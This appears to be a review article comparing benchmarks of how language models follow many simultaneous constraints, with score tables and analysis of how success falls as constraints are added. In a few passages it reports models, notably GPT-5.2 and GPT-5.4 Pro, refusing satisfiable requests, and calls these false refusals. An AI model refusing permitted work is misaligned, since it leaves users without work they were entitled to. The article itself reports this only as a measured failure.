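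Leading models scored below 50% on IFBench in mid-2025. By June 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. On AdvancedIF, He et al. reported 77.9% for GPT-5 and 74.7% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. LLM Stats' *AdvancedIF Leaderboard* has since listed 85.0% for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1. The table also gives the margin of error calculated from the number of prompts.

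| Test set | Prompts | Highest score | Model | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF | 1,645 | 85.0% | MAI-Thinking-1 | 1.7 |
| IFBench | 300 | 83.3% | Grok 4.3 | 4.2 |
| IFHierBench | 600 | 53.7% | GPT-5.5 | 4.0 |
| COMPLEXIF, program-checked part | 1,245 | 48.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.8 |
| ComplexConstraints | 75 | under 40% | not named | 11 |

The IFBench leaders are too close to rank. The AdvancedIF record is less certain than its small margin suggests. The leaderboard lists only two models, both from Microsoft, and the lead over GPT-5 is 7.1 points. Changing the judge model moved the average score on COMPLEXIF by the same amount. The IFBench, IFHierBench and COMPLEXIF scores are for models from the first half of 2026, so newer models may well do better.

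COMPLEXIF takes its program-checked constraints from IFBench, yet the best score reported on it is far lower than the best on IFBench. Different models and settings account for some of the gap, but Xu and colleagues ran seven open-weight models on both benchmarks, and each model's COMPLEXIF score was 46–67% of its IFBench score. A test built from familiar constraint types can evidently still be hard if its prompts combine several of them or if its builders choose the harder types more often.

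## What happens as constraints are added?

Models score far lower on COMPLEXIF, which combines familiar constraint types, than on IFBench. Measuring how much of such a gap comes from the number of constraints requires a test that varies that number and holds everything else as steady as possible. CSE, Vasileva's program-checked benchmark, does this for one to twelve mixed constraints.

### From one constraint to twelve

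Each CSE prompt asks for a short text on a topic and adds constraints drawn at random from 36 types. For example, one prompt with four constraints asks for an essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". The numbers in the constraints come from the same ranges regardless of how many constraints a prompt has, so a word-count target is between 40 and 60 words whether it is the only constraint or one of twelve. The constraints appear in random order, which had almost no effect on the results.

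Many random combinations of constraints are impossible to satisfy, so a program rejects them before testing. It discards about a third of combinations of four constraints and 98% of those of twelve, which is why the test stops at twelve. Vasileva ran 15 models on 4,527 prompts, a small share of them deliberately impossible, and made 369,753 checks.

Averaged over the models, CSR (the share of constraints met) falls steadily. With *k* constraints in the prompt, it is close to

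CSR(*k*) = 72.0% × 0.922^(*k*−1)

so each added constraint lowers the rate to 92.2% of what it was. Vasileva fitted this curve to the results for one to eight constraints, and it then predicted the results for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 points. ISR (the share of responses that meet every constraint) falls much faster. At eight constraints, CSR is still about 41%, but ISR is 5.7%. At twelve, the figures are 29.2% and 1.4%.

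| Model | CSR, 1 constraint | 4 constraints | 8 constraints | 12 constraints | ISR first below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 constraints |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80.3% | 73.3% | 50.2% | 23.5% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 28.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 3 |
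| GPT-5.2 | 68.4% | 51.2% | 23.3% | 15.3% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 16.9% | 14.7% | 11.8% | 1 |
| All 15 models | 70.7% | 55.7% | 40.7% | 29.2% | – |

Twelve of the 15 models drop below 50% ISR at three constraints or fewer. By this measure, Vasileva's conclusion that reliable instruction following breaks down beyond five or six constraints is true only of the two strongest models. The paper's fitted curve for ISR shows no sudden change at a critical number of constraints, although Vasileva calls the decline a "phase transition". On that curve, each added constraint removes a little under a third of the remaining faultless responses, so the second constraint removes more of them than any later one.

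Vasileva compared how often models meet each type of constraint on its own and found that the constraints in longer prompts are no harder on average than those in shorter ones. ISR starts at 94% for prompts made only of easy constraints and at 44% for prompts made only of hard ones, but falls to about 1.5% for both at nine to twelve constraints.

### Responses that fail as a whole

Part of the decline is due more to the test's limit on response length than to the constraints. Most models could write at most 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) per response, including any reasoning before the answer. Claude 4.7 Opus was allowed 16,384. It ranked second of the 15 models with that limit and tenth with 4,096. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped below 50% ISR at three constraints with a smaller limit and at five with a larger one.

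A model tends to fail most of its constraints at once when it runs out of tokens before it reaches the answer, declares the request impossible, or leaves out the answer tags. Without the tags, the program scores the model's reasoning along with its answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in only 47% of its responses, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73%. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro failed a request that was possible to satisfy, they had refused it about half the time.

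Those five models are also the five whose CSR falls fastest. Averaging the published figures for the two groups separately gives very different curves:

| Models | CSR, 1 constraint | CSR, 8 constraints |
|---|---|---|
| The five with many missing tags or refusals | 73.1% | 21.0% |
| The other ten | 69.5% | 50.8% |

For the ten, each added constraint lowers CSR by about 4%, about half the 7.8% in the formula for all 15. A developer who can raise the token limit or change how a program extracts the answer therefore shouldn't expect the steeper decline. Missing tags and false refusals are still failures to do what the user asked, though, and more constraints may well make both more likely.

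The scoring also treats refusals differently from model to model. It excludes the 340 prompts that Anthropic's safety filter blocked for Claude 4.7 Opus, but counts a written refusal by a GPT model as a failure.

### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva explains the fall in ISR by multiplication. If failures are independent, the chance of meeting every constraint is the product of the separate chances, which shrinks as constraints are added even if none of them conflict.

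The evidence is a correlation, φ, calculated for 601 pairs of constraint types. It is 0 when two constraints fail independently and 1 when they always fail together. The average was 0.067, and 54% of the pairs were within 0.05 of zero. The highest values, around 0.5, were for pairs of constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with one sentence too few fails both a constraint that requires an exact number of sentences and one that requires the first letters of the sentences to spell a word.

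This shows that particular pairs are close to independent, but multiplying average rates can still give the wrong ISR. At eight constraints the average CSR is 40.7%, so multiplying predicts an ISR of 0.407⁸, or 0.08%. The actual ISR is 5.7%, about 70 times as high. Much of the difference comes from averaging over unequal models, because GPT-5.5 alone produced a large share of the faultless responses. Raising each model's own CSR to the eighth power and then averaging gives 1.5%, still only about a quarter of the actual figure.

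Several things could account for the rest. Some prompts happen to contain mostly easy constraints. Some responses fail as a whole, which concentrates many failures in a few responses. Weak correlations also add up, since eight constraints form 28 pairs. With eight constraints, Claude 4.7 Opus meets each one 66.3% of the time. If failures were independent, a model with that rate would meet all eight in 3.7% of its responses. Even a weak correlation of 0.067 between every pair of verdicts would roughly double that to 7.6%, under a standard model of correlated outcomes (the beta-binomial).

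With fewer constraints, multiplication predicts most models' results well. Raising a model's CSR at *k* constraints to the power *k* estimates how often it satisfies all *k*. For 12 of the 15 models, this estimate first falls below 50% at the same number of constraints as the measured rate. For the three strongest it is too pessimistic, predicting six constraints instead of seven for GPT-5.5, four instead of six for Claude 4.7 Opus, and three instead of four for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

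Vasileva also reports that ISR is higher than it would be if constraints were independent, for every number of constraints up to eleven. The gap is largest, at 26.4 points, for a single constraint. This is evidently because the prediction uses each constraint's average pass rate over all prompts, including long ones, which is lower than its pass rate alone. The single-constraint gap can't come from constraints helping each other, since there is only one.

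### When constraints get in each other's way

CSE was also likely to show independence because its program removes impossible combinations of constraints and its design process avoids constraints that fix several features of the text at once. Ordinary prompts are not screened for either problem.

In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) deliberately left it out. They added between one and 20 instructions to requests for advice, drawing them at random from a pool of 22 that programs can check, such as "output valid JSON", "use at most 50 words" or "cite three sources". The table gives CSR.

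| Model | 1 instruction | 5 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 82.7% | 62.1% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9% | 82.3% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.4% | 84.5% | 25.9% | 20.0% |

Some of this fall was unavoidable because 15 of the 231 possible pairs of instructions are logically impossible to satisfy together. Nine of those pairs involve JSON. A prompt with 20 instructions leaves out only two of the 22, so nearly every such prompt contains at least one impossible pair. In one example with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini produced valid JSON and therefore could not add the Markdown heading or the closing "Summary:" line that the prompt also required.

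Anand and Chattaraj found that, of the 216 pairs of constraints that a response could satisfy, about 12% fail together more often than the separate rates predict. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never combined exactly five bullet points with a section headed "Assumptions", though the two are compatible. The 12% figure is uncertain because it falls outside its own reported confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%, and Anand and Chattaraj concede that the count depends on the statistical rule. The pattern of conflicts is better supported because it was similar, though far from identical, across all three models.

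Checking pairs also misses conflicts that arise only among three or more constraints. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) gives the example of limits on the number of words, the number of sentences and the words per sentence, any two of which are easier to meet than all three. For prompts with ten instructions, it found a correlation of −0.37 between how much the instructions conflict and how many a model follows. Conflict therefore explains part of the decline, and the paper concludes that the growing number of instructions also has a separate effect.

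ISR falls below the product of the separate rates if meeting one constraint makes another harder to meet, and rises above it if some requests are harder than others on every constraint. CSE removes the worst conflicts between constraints but keeps the differences in difficulty between requests, so it isn't surprising that its ISR is above the product.

### One to three constraints in COMPLEXIF

COMPLEXIF covers a much smaller range, but Xu and colleagues publish enough detail to separate the reasons multiplication fails. The table shows averages over 14 models on the program-checked tasks. The last two rows are calculated from the published pass rates.

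| | 1 constraint | 2 constraints | 3 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 573 | 457 | 215 |
| CSR | 33.4% | 40.1% | 37.6% |
| ISR | 33.4% | 20.5% | 12.5% |
| ISR predicted from the average rate for one constraint | – | 11.2% | 3.7% |
| ISR predicted from each model's CSR in the same column | – | 17.2% | 6.2% |

Models meet a single constraint a third of the time. With two constraints, the ISR is about twice the 11% expected if models met each one independently at that rate, and with three it is about three times the expected 4%.

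One reason is that CSR rises when a second constraint is added, which is the opposite of what happens in CSE. Models probably don't find constraints easier in company. The more likely cause is the solvability filter, which drops a task if a strong model fails it eight times in a row. A hard constraint is much less likely to survive the filter in combination with others than alone, so the remaining tasks with several constraints contain easier ones on average. (The constraint types also differ somewhat between the columns, because six types never appear with others and the team later rebalanced the set.)

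Using each model's own CSR for tasks of the same size controls for the filter's effect on average difficulty and for differences between models, and raises the prediction to 17.2% and 6.2%. Xu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a slightly smaller set of tasks and found that models still beat the prediction by 3.0 points with two constraints and 6.0 points with three. They attribute this to tasks that make all of their constraints hard to satisfy.

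The filter also complicates this comparison because it removes every combination that the strong model couldn't manage, including those in which two constraints conflict. These tasks would have pulled ISR below the product. COMPLEXIF's results therefore can't show that constraints in ordinary requests are as compatible as its own.

Stronger models score higher on single constraints, but most models' scores fall by a similar proportion as constraints are added. The Claude and open-weight models score between 16.4% and 40.7% with one constraint, and each falls to about a third of its initial score with three. Only the two Gemini models retain about half.

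Tasks in the second part of COMPLEXIF have up to 20 constraints each. Most of these are semantic constraints, which look more like what people ask for. The predictions in the last column are again calculated from the published rates, on the assumption that failures are independent.

| Checklist items per task | Tasks | CSR | ISR | ISR predicted from CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 215 | 87.1% | 75.7% | 73% |
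| 4–6 | 526 | 91.7% | 71.7% | 64% |
| 7–9 | 470 | 92.5% | 64.5% | 54% |
| 10–14 | 236 | 88.6% | 42.1% | 25% |
| 15–20 | 24 | 84.2% | 28.3% | 6% |

ISR still falls with every step, but far more slowly than in CSE, because models meet each item about nine times in ten. The gap between the actual and predicted figures widens as items are added. Each checklist belongs to a single request and its items often concern the same thing, so failures probably cluster more than they would in a random mixture. The last row covers only 24 tasks, and this part also went through a solvability filter.

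Judge models may also overstate how well models follow long lists of instructions. Kutomanov (2026) notes in *Instruction Capacity* that *When Instructions Multiply* tested models on ten instructions at once, and that a judge model rated 65.7% of responses faultless, while programmatic checks rated 21.3% faultless. Those instructions were IFEval-style, which judge models assess poorly, so the error may be smaller for semantic constraints.

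Coding tasks show the same decline. In *SWE-IF* (2025), most advanced models given three or more instructions followed all of them in fewer than half of the tasks. Even the best model followed a single instruction less than 90% of the time. Adding instructions doesn't necessarily make the code less likely to work, though. In the coding part of *When Instructions Multiply*, the share of programs that passed their tests stayed fairly stable as instructions were added, but the share that both passed and followed every instruction fell.

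### Hundreds of keywords

Results on the IFScale benchmark are very different. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included a list of required words taken from company filings, such as "revenue" or "liquidity". They raised the number of words, each a constraint, from 10 to 500 in steps of ten, with five runs at each step. A program searched each report for the words. If a model refused or wrote an incoherent report, they ran the prompt again.

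The scores are the share of required words that appear, which makes them a CSR.

| Model | 10 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 100% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| Grok 3 | 100% | 98.8% | 86.2% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 94.4% | 77.2% | 42.9% |
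| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

The results, from July 2025, show three patterns of decline. The best reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, stayed almost perfect up to 150 words or more and then dropped. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined at a roughly constant rate. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout lost most of their accuracy early and then levelled off.

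The models mostly left words out. Much less often, they changed a word's form, such as writing "accountable" for "accountability". With around 150 to 200 words on the list, most models were more likely to miss the later ones, but at higher numbers this bias faded and they missed words from all over the list. Some reports also stopped making much sense as reports. With 500 words required, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list.

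In May 2026 Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring and evaluating AI agents, repeated the test. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) first re-ran three of the 2025 models with the original prompt and word list. The new scores were within 3 points of the old ones for short lists and within about 10 points for lists of 500 words, so the test appears to be reproducible.

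The newer models scored 100% at 500 words, and Arize had to build a vocabulary of 10,000 words to find their limits.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | starts to drop words at around 750 and misses nearly half at 2,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | meets about half at 5,000, and refuses many prompts |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | does very well up to 5,000, then often uses up its output limit on reasoning |
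| GPT-5.5 | includes 99% up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000 |

According to Arize, leading models began to lose track at 200–300 words in 2025 and at about 2,000 in 2026, which it calls a tenfold improvement. Models have clearly improved at this task, though the exact factor depends on the model. The measurements are rough. The experiment used only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro, including trial runs. Claude's safety filter reacted to combinations of words that seemed dangerous, so the team removed such words from the list and repeated many prompts.

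The headline is stronger than the test supports. Arize concludes that developers can now put very long lists of instructions into a single prompt, the kind of prompt its customers would need to monitor. It concedes that including named words is only a proxy for following other kinds of instruction.

### Why the two results differ

CSE also covers all four 2026 models that Arize tested, so the difference can't come from testing different models. GPT-5.5 includes 99% of 5,000 required words but meets only 80.2% of eight mixed constraints. DeepSeek V4 Pro is nearly perfect with several hundred required words but meets 12.1% of eight mixed constraints, though missing tags and the token limit explain part of the low score.

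Required words are among the easiest constraints. A model can put a word wherever it fits, and nothing it writes later will undo that. But it can still break a length limit in the last sentence. If the tenants' notice already has 79 words, for example, adding a required "please" breaks the limit. CSE's required-words constraint, which uses a short list, passes 98% of the time alone and 80% over all prompts, both well above average.

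That list also shows that the benchmarks count constraints differently. "Include the words solar, carbon and wind" is one constraint in CSE and would be three in IFScale. Kutomanov objects to both ways of counting, because the number of instructions doesn't measure the load on a model if the instructions overlap or differ in difficulty. He instead uses rules that are all alike, each replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could handle 37 or 38 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. It could handle only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing, so a model's capacity isn't a single number even when the rules are all alike.

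Most of the remaining disagreement is between CSR and ISR. Under independence, with each constraint met at rate *c*, ISR drops below one half once the number of constraints exceeds

ln 0.5 / ln *c* ≈ 0.69 / (1 − *c*)

so cutting the failure rate to a tenth allows about ten times as many constraints.

| Each constraint met | All 5 met | All 10 met | ISR first below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 4 constraints |
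| 90% | 59% | 35% | 7 |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 14 |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 693 |

Models that meet each constraint 90% and 99% of the time have similar constraint satisfaction rates (CSR), but the first fails about half of its requests at seven constraints and the second at 69. This is why a model can fail with seven mixed constraints but handle long lists of required words.

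The formula also shows how high the per-word rate must be for a report to include every keyword. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 words lacks 50 of them, and a model would need a rate of 99.986% per word to have an even chance of including them all. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro included 98.4% of the words when given 100, so if failures were independent, only one report in five would have been complete. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested between 10 and 160 rules at once. According to Kutomanov, who reviews what appears to be the same experiment, flawless responses had practically disappeared by 80 rules for all five models.

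Reliability on a single constraint is not enough to predict how a model will handle many, because *c* changes with the number of constraints. GPT-5.5 meets 98.4% of CSE's constraints when they come one at a time. If it kept that rate, its ISR would stay above 50% until the 43rd constraint. Instead, its ISR drops below 50% at the seventh, when the model meets only 83.8% of the constraints. For the strongest model, most of the collapse comes from the failure rate rising tenfold, from 1.6% to 16.2%, although Vasileva attributes it purely to the accumulation of small failure rates. A property manager who wants to know whether a model can handle a notice with ten requirements should therefore test it on notices with ten, because good results on notices with two or three will overstate its reliability.

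## Which types of constraint do models break most?

Models often fail to write an exact number of words or to follow a rule that applies to every word or sentence of the response, but they seldom get the tone or audience wrong or leave out a required word.

On CFBench, models from 2024 were weakest on contradictory constraints, lexical constraints (those on particular words), word counts and sentence counts. Contradictory constraints were bound to rank low, since no response can satisfy them together. The models were strongest on the number of documents and on writing for a given audience. As Vasileva notes, the models that Qin and colleagues tested on InFoBench did best on content and style, less well on format, and worst on number and linguistic constraints.

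### Is form harder than meaning?

COMPLEXIF seems to show that models break program-checked constraints more often than semantic ones. Xu and colleagues tested 14 models from 2025 and 2026, which met 90.6% of the constraints in the mostly semantic half of the benchmark and 37.5% in the program-checked half.

However, the semantic constraints resemble what users often ask for, such as keeping a persona, while the program-checked ones come from IFBench, which Pyatkin and colleagues designed to be unfamiliar to models. The cap of 50 tasks per constraint type also probably gave the harder types more weight.

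The semantic half allows a fairer comparison because programs also check about a fifth of its items, such as word counts and required phrases. Models met 90.6% of all items in this half and about 90% of those that went to a judge model, so they must have met roughly 85–95% of the program-checked items. Models therefore seem to handle ordinary demands on form and meaning about equally well. The 37.5% mainly reflects how unusual IFBench's constraints are.

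Models also meet some of those constraints far more often than others. The table gives the average share of constraints the 14 models met in each IFBench family, along with the lowest and highest score of any model.

| Family | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 19.7% | 11.7% | 48.3% |
| Custom | 21.5% | 10.9% | 32.6% |
| Repeat | 23.6% | 7.0% | 41.0% |
| Words | 33.4% | 16.4% | 68.9% |
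| Count | 41.4% | 31.4% | 71.4% |
| Ratio | 51.7% | 40.5% | 73.7% |
| Format | 53.1% | 32.0% | 73.2% |

The order is similar across models, and the sentence and custom families are among the three hardest for all of them. The hardest single constraint is to write a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the models failed all 369 of their attempts at it. Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied it in 4 of 31 tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2.

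CSE has a less strict version that only requires the first words of the sentences to be in alphabetical order. Models meet it 91% of the time when it is the only constraint, so a type's score can depend as much on the version tested as on the type.

### Easy alone, hard in combination

CSE tests each of its 36 constraint types alone and with others, on 15 models released between 2024 and 2026. The table shows ten of them. The second column of figures is an average over all prompts, which have between one and twelve constraints. The last column is the average partial score, which gives credit for near misses and is calculated from the published figures.

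| Constraint | Met alone | Met over all prompts | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out a given word | 98% | 90% | 100% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% | 99% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% | 82% |
| Bullet list with an exact number of items | 99% | 67% | 70% |
| Exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% | 74% |
| Leave out a given letter | 47% | 51% | 100% |
| Keep every word within a length range | 82% | 47% | 97% |
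| Exact number of paragraphs, with a minimum length | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| Begin each sentence with the last word of the one before | 86% | 30% | 53% |
| Use no word twice | 47% | 28% | 79% |

How well models meet a constraint on its own is a poor guide to how well they meet it when it is combined with others. Paragraph-count and forbidden-word constraints seem equally easy alone, but across all prompts models meet the first 40% of the time and the second 90%. Vasileva estimates that structural constraints, such as sentence and paragraph counts, lose about 7.3% of their initial pass rate with each added constraint, while lexical constraints lose about 3.6%.

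Part of this contrast comes from responses that fail as a whole, such as refusals. A refusal usually contains neither the forbidden word nor any digits, so it passes both bans, but it fails nearly every requirement for a specific count. Some models often refuse long lists of constraints, which makes the average pass rates for the bans higher than they would be if programs scored only genuine attempts.

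### Nearly meeting a constraint

Partial scores show how close failed responses came to meeting the constraint. For bullet lists, the partial score is only three points above the pass rate, so a model usually either produces the right list or gets little credit. For word lengths, the partial score is 50 points above the pass rate, and most responses that fail the strict check have only a few words outside the range.

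Simple arithmetic can produce a gap of that size. Suppose a constraint has to hold at *n* points in a text and the model slips at each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then meets the constraint with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of 50 words independently has a 98.6% chance of being a permitted length, the average response gets 98.6% of its words right, but only 49% of responses get them all right. The probabilities multiply across words within this one constraint, just as they multiply across constraints and lower ISR when a request has many.

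It also suggests why avoiding a forbidden word is much easier for a model than avoiding a forbidden letter. Both bans apply to the whole response, but a model has no reason to use the banned word in most sentences, while a common letter appears in nearly every line.

Vasileva calls the difference between partial score and pass rate the "comprehension-maintenance gap", and takes a large gap to mean that a model understands a constraint but cannot follow it throughout the response. Across the 36 constraint types, those with larger gaps lose more of their pass rate as constraints are added (rank correlation −0.58). On this account, when constraints are combined, models still meet those that take a single decision, such as including a word, but fail those they must track to the end of the response.

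That is plausible, but the partial score is a doubtful measure of understanding. If it is the share of characters that obey a letter ban, a text that ignores the ban would still score about 96% for a letter that makes up 4% of ordinary English. The forbidden letter is also an exception to the pattern. Its gap is among the largest, yet models meet it slightly more often across all prompts than when it is the only constraint, possibly because other constraints, such as CSE's word counts of 40 to 60, shorten the response and leave fewer chances to use the letter.

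Vasileva also looked at where models first use a forbidden letter. In 70.6% of 4,022 genuine failures, the letter first appeared in the first fifth of the response. She interprets this as an early slip rather than a gradual loss of control, but a model that ignored the ban would also break it almost at once, so the position alone can't show whether the model slipped or ignored the ban. Of 5,267 failed checks on this constraint, 989 were refusals, most of them by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro.

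### Why counts go wrong

Models count small numbers of large units well. In CSE, they meet sentence counts, paragraph counts and list lengths 99–100% of the time when each is the only constraint. They are much worse at counting words and characters, producing the exact number of either at most 15% of the time across all prompts.

A likely reason is that a model writes in tokens, so it has no direct access to the number of words or letters. It also writes each word before the total is settled. Changes made to meet another constraint can then throw off a correct count. If the property manager asks for a notice of exactly four sentences that includes an emergency phone number, a model that adds a fifth sentence for the phone number breaks the length constraint.

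A model can break a counting constraint even when it checks its work. One CSE prompt asked for seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted the sentences, counted the words, noticed that the second had 11 and needed 10, and revised it. The sentences in its final answer had 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9 words, so only the third and fifth matched, and the other two pairs each differed by one. The model plainly understood the request but lost track of the word counts while editing.

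Models may do little better than chance on some counting constraints. When the total number of words must be divisible by a given number, models succeed 24% of the time if that is the only constraint and 22% of the time across all prompts. For a divisor of five, a text of random length would pass 20% of the time.

Whether such errors affect the results depends on how strict the check is. Purpura and colleagues tested seven models in November 2025 and published their benchmark in January 2026. Their programs score each response from 0 to 1 and pass any score of 0.5 or higher. All seven models passed the limit of 25 words per sentence at least 99.5% of the time. If the score is the share of sentences that comply, a response can pass with nearly half of its sentences too long. CSE's strict checks would fail a response for a single long sentence, so the two benchmarks can give very different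 results for similar constraints.

### Constraints on one part of the text

A constraint on part of a text brings a further task, which is finding the right part. *LexInstructEval* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 2,475 instructions, about half in English and half in Chinese. Each constraint has a path to a piece of text, a relation and a value. If the last sentence of the second paragraph must have exactly eight words, for example, the checking program proceeds as follows:

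1. Split the response into paragraphs and take the second.
2. Split that paragraph into sentences and take the last.
3. Count its words and compare the number with eight.

If a constraint applies to several pieces of text, such as every paragraph, it counts as failed when any one of them breaks it. The program's results matched the judgments of human experts on 97% of a sample of 500.

Ren and colleagues tested 31 models released between 2024 and July 2025. The table gives strict accuracy, which requires the response to pass without clean-up.

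| Model | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|
| o3 | 70.2% |
| o4-mini | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 25.6% |

On the instructions graded hard, o3 fell to 49.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 32.3%, while DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4 fell below 20%. The grade depends on both the number of constraints and the length of the path, so these scores can't show which of the two lowers accuracy more. Ren and colleagues separated them for o3 and DeepSeek-R1 and found that lengthening the path usually reduced accuracy more than adding a constraint with a short path. The best models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

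The results also differ by language. o3 scored 13 points higher in Chinese than in English, but the two sets of instructions are not translations of each other, so the English set may just be harder.

In LIFT, from October 2026, Goldstein and colleagues found that leading models did much better on documents in which each constraint applies to one named section than on documents in which every constraint applies to the whole. They scored models with a weighted form of CSR. This result seems at first to conflict with the findings above.

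| Model | One section | Whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The documents with sections have many more constraints in total, which explains the small model GPT-5 nano's low first score. When Goldstein and colleagues compared only tasks with ten constraints or fewer, all but one of the models did significantly worse on whole documents.

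Whole documents probably score lower because a longer text gives the model more chances to break a constraint. A demand for capital letters throughout, for example, is easier to meet for one section than for five. The judge model is unlikely to be the cause. In a separate test on 305 answers, it accepted 292 when it saw the whole document, although people had rejected 78 of them. A judge that lenient would raise the scores for whole documents.

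*LexInstructEval* and LIFT are therefore compatible. In LIFT, the model writes the section under its own heading, so it is always clear which constraints apply. Models are bad at counting, and in *LexInstructEval* they often have to count to find the right sentence or word.

Adding constraints elsewhere in a document barely lowers a strong model's score on a given section. LIFT has four levels of constraint density, from few to numerous. When the number of constraints in a section was held fixed, each one-level increase in density in the rest of the document lowered that section's score by about 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.5% for GPT-5.5, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5 nano.

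### Lists, tables, code and letter case

In LIFT, every leading model scores nearly perfectly on reproducing the outline, the number of emoji and the required content of a section. Their scores differ most on lists, tables, code snippets and letter case. Kimi K3 scores 0.98 on code snippets, while three other leading models score between 0.73 and 0.83. Claude Sonnet 4.6 falls behind mainly on lists and tables.

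LIFT and CSE test tables differently. CSE uses a program to count rows and columns, which models get right 94% of the time when nothing else is required. LIFT uses a judge model to check whether the table covers the requested content, such as a comparison of lymphatic and blood vessels, so a well-formatted table on the wrong subject fails. Even when it saw only the relevant part of the text, the judge accepted 45 of the 78 answers that people had rejected, so the near-perfect scores for content are probably too high.

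Models also differed widely on lists in the test by Purpura and colleagues, which required the body of a text to consist of lists marked only with dashes. Llama 3.3 70B complied 98.6% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 66.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 42.2% and DeepSeek-R1 8B 7.0%. Some models may have written good lists but marked them with asterisks. Vasileva's audit of CSE found 101 responses that failed for this reason. If so, the low scores reflect a formatting habit that a user could easily correct, more than an inability to write lists.

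### Do models handle prohibitions badly?

In CSE, models leave out a forbidden word 90% of the time across all prompts and include required words 80% of the time. These results give little support, as a general rule, to the common advice to tell a model what to do instead of what to avoid. That advice assumes that naming a thing makes the model more likely to produce it.

The comparison is not quite fair, because a prompt may require several words but forbids only one. A model that never saw the ban might also avoid the forbidden word, because the text didn't need it. A letter ban is a stricter test, because a letter with a frequency of 4% would be missing by chance from fewer than one in 10,000 texts of 250 letters. A pass rate of about half therefore shows that the ban has a large effect.

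Purpura and colleagues tested two prohibitions that each have a close positive counterpart, using prompts for marketing emails, product reviews, help pages and staff memos. The table shows how often each model complied.

| Model | Use given keywords | Avoid given keywords | Support every claim | Avoid unsupported superlatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.4% | 99.6% | 93.3% | 74.6% |
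| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 99.9% | 77.7% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 88.3% | 91.1% | 80.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.6% | 90.6% | 92.8% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.4% | 82.2% | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.4% | 80.9% | 79.6% | 69.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 93.7% | 74.8% | 81.0% | 73.0% |

Results for keywords depend on the model. Both Llama models, Qwen3 and Mixtral scored 7 to 19 points lower on avoiding words than on using them. The other three did better at avoiding them, and the two commercial models almost never used a forbidden keyword. The advice may have been sound for some models but is probably out of date for the leading ones.

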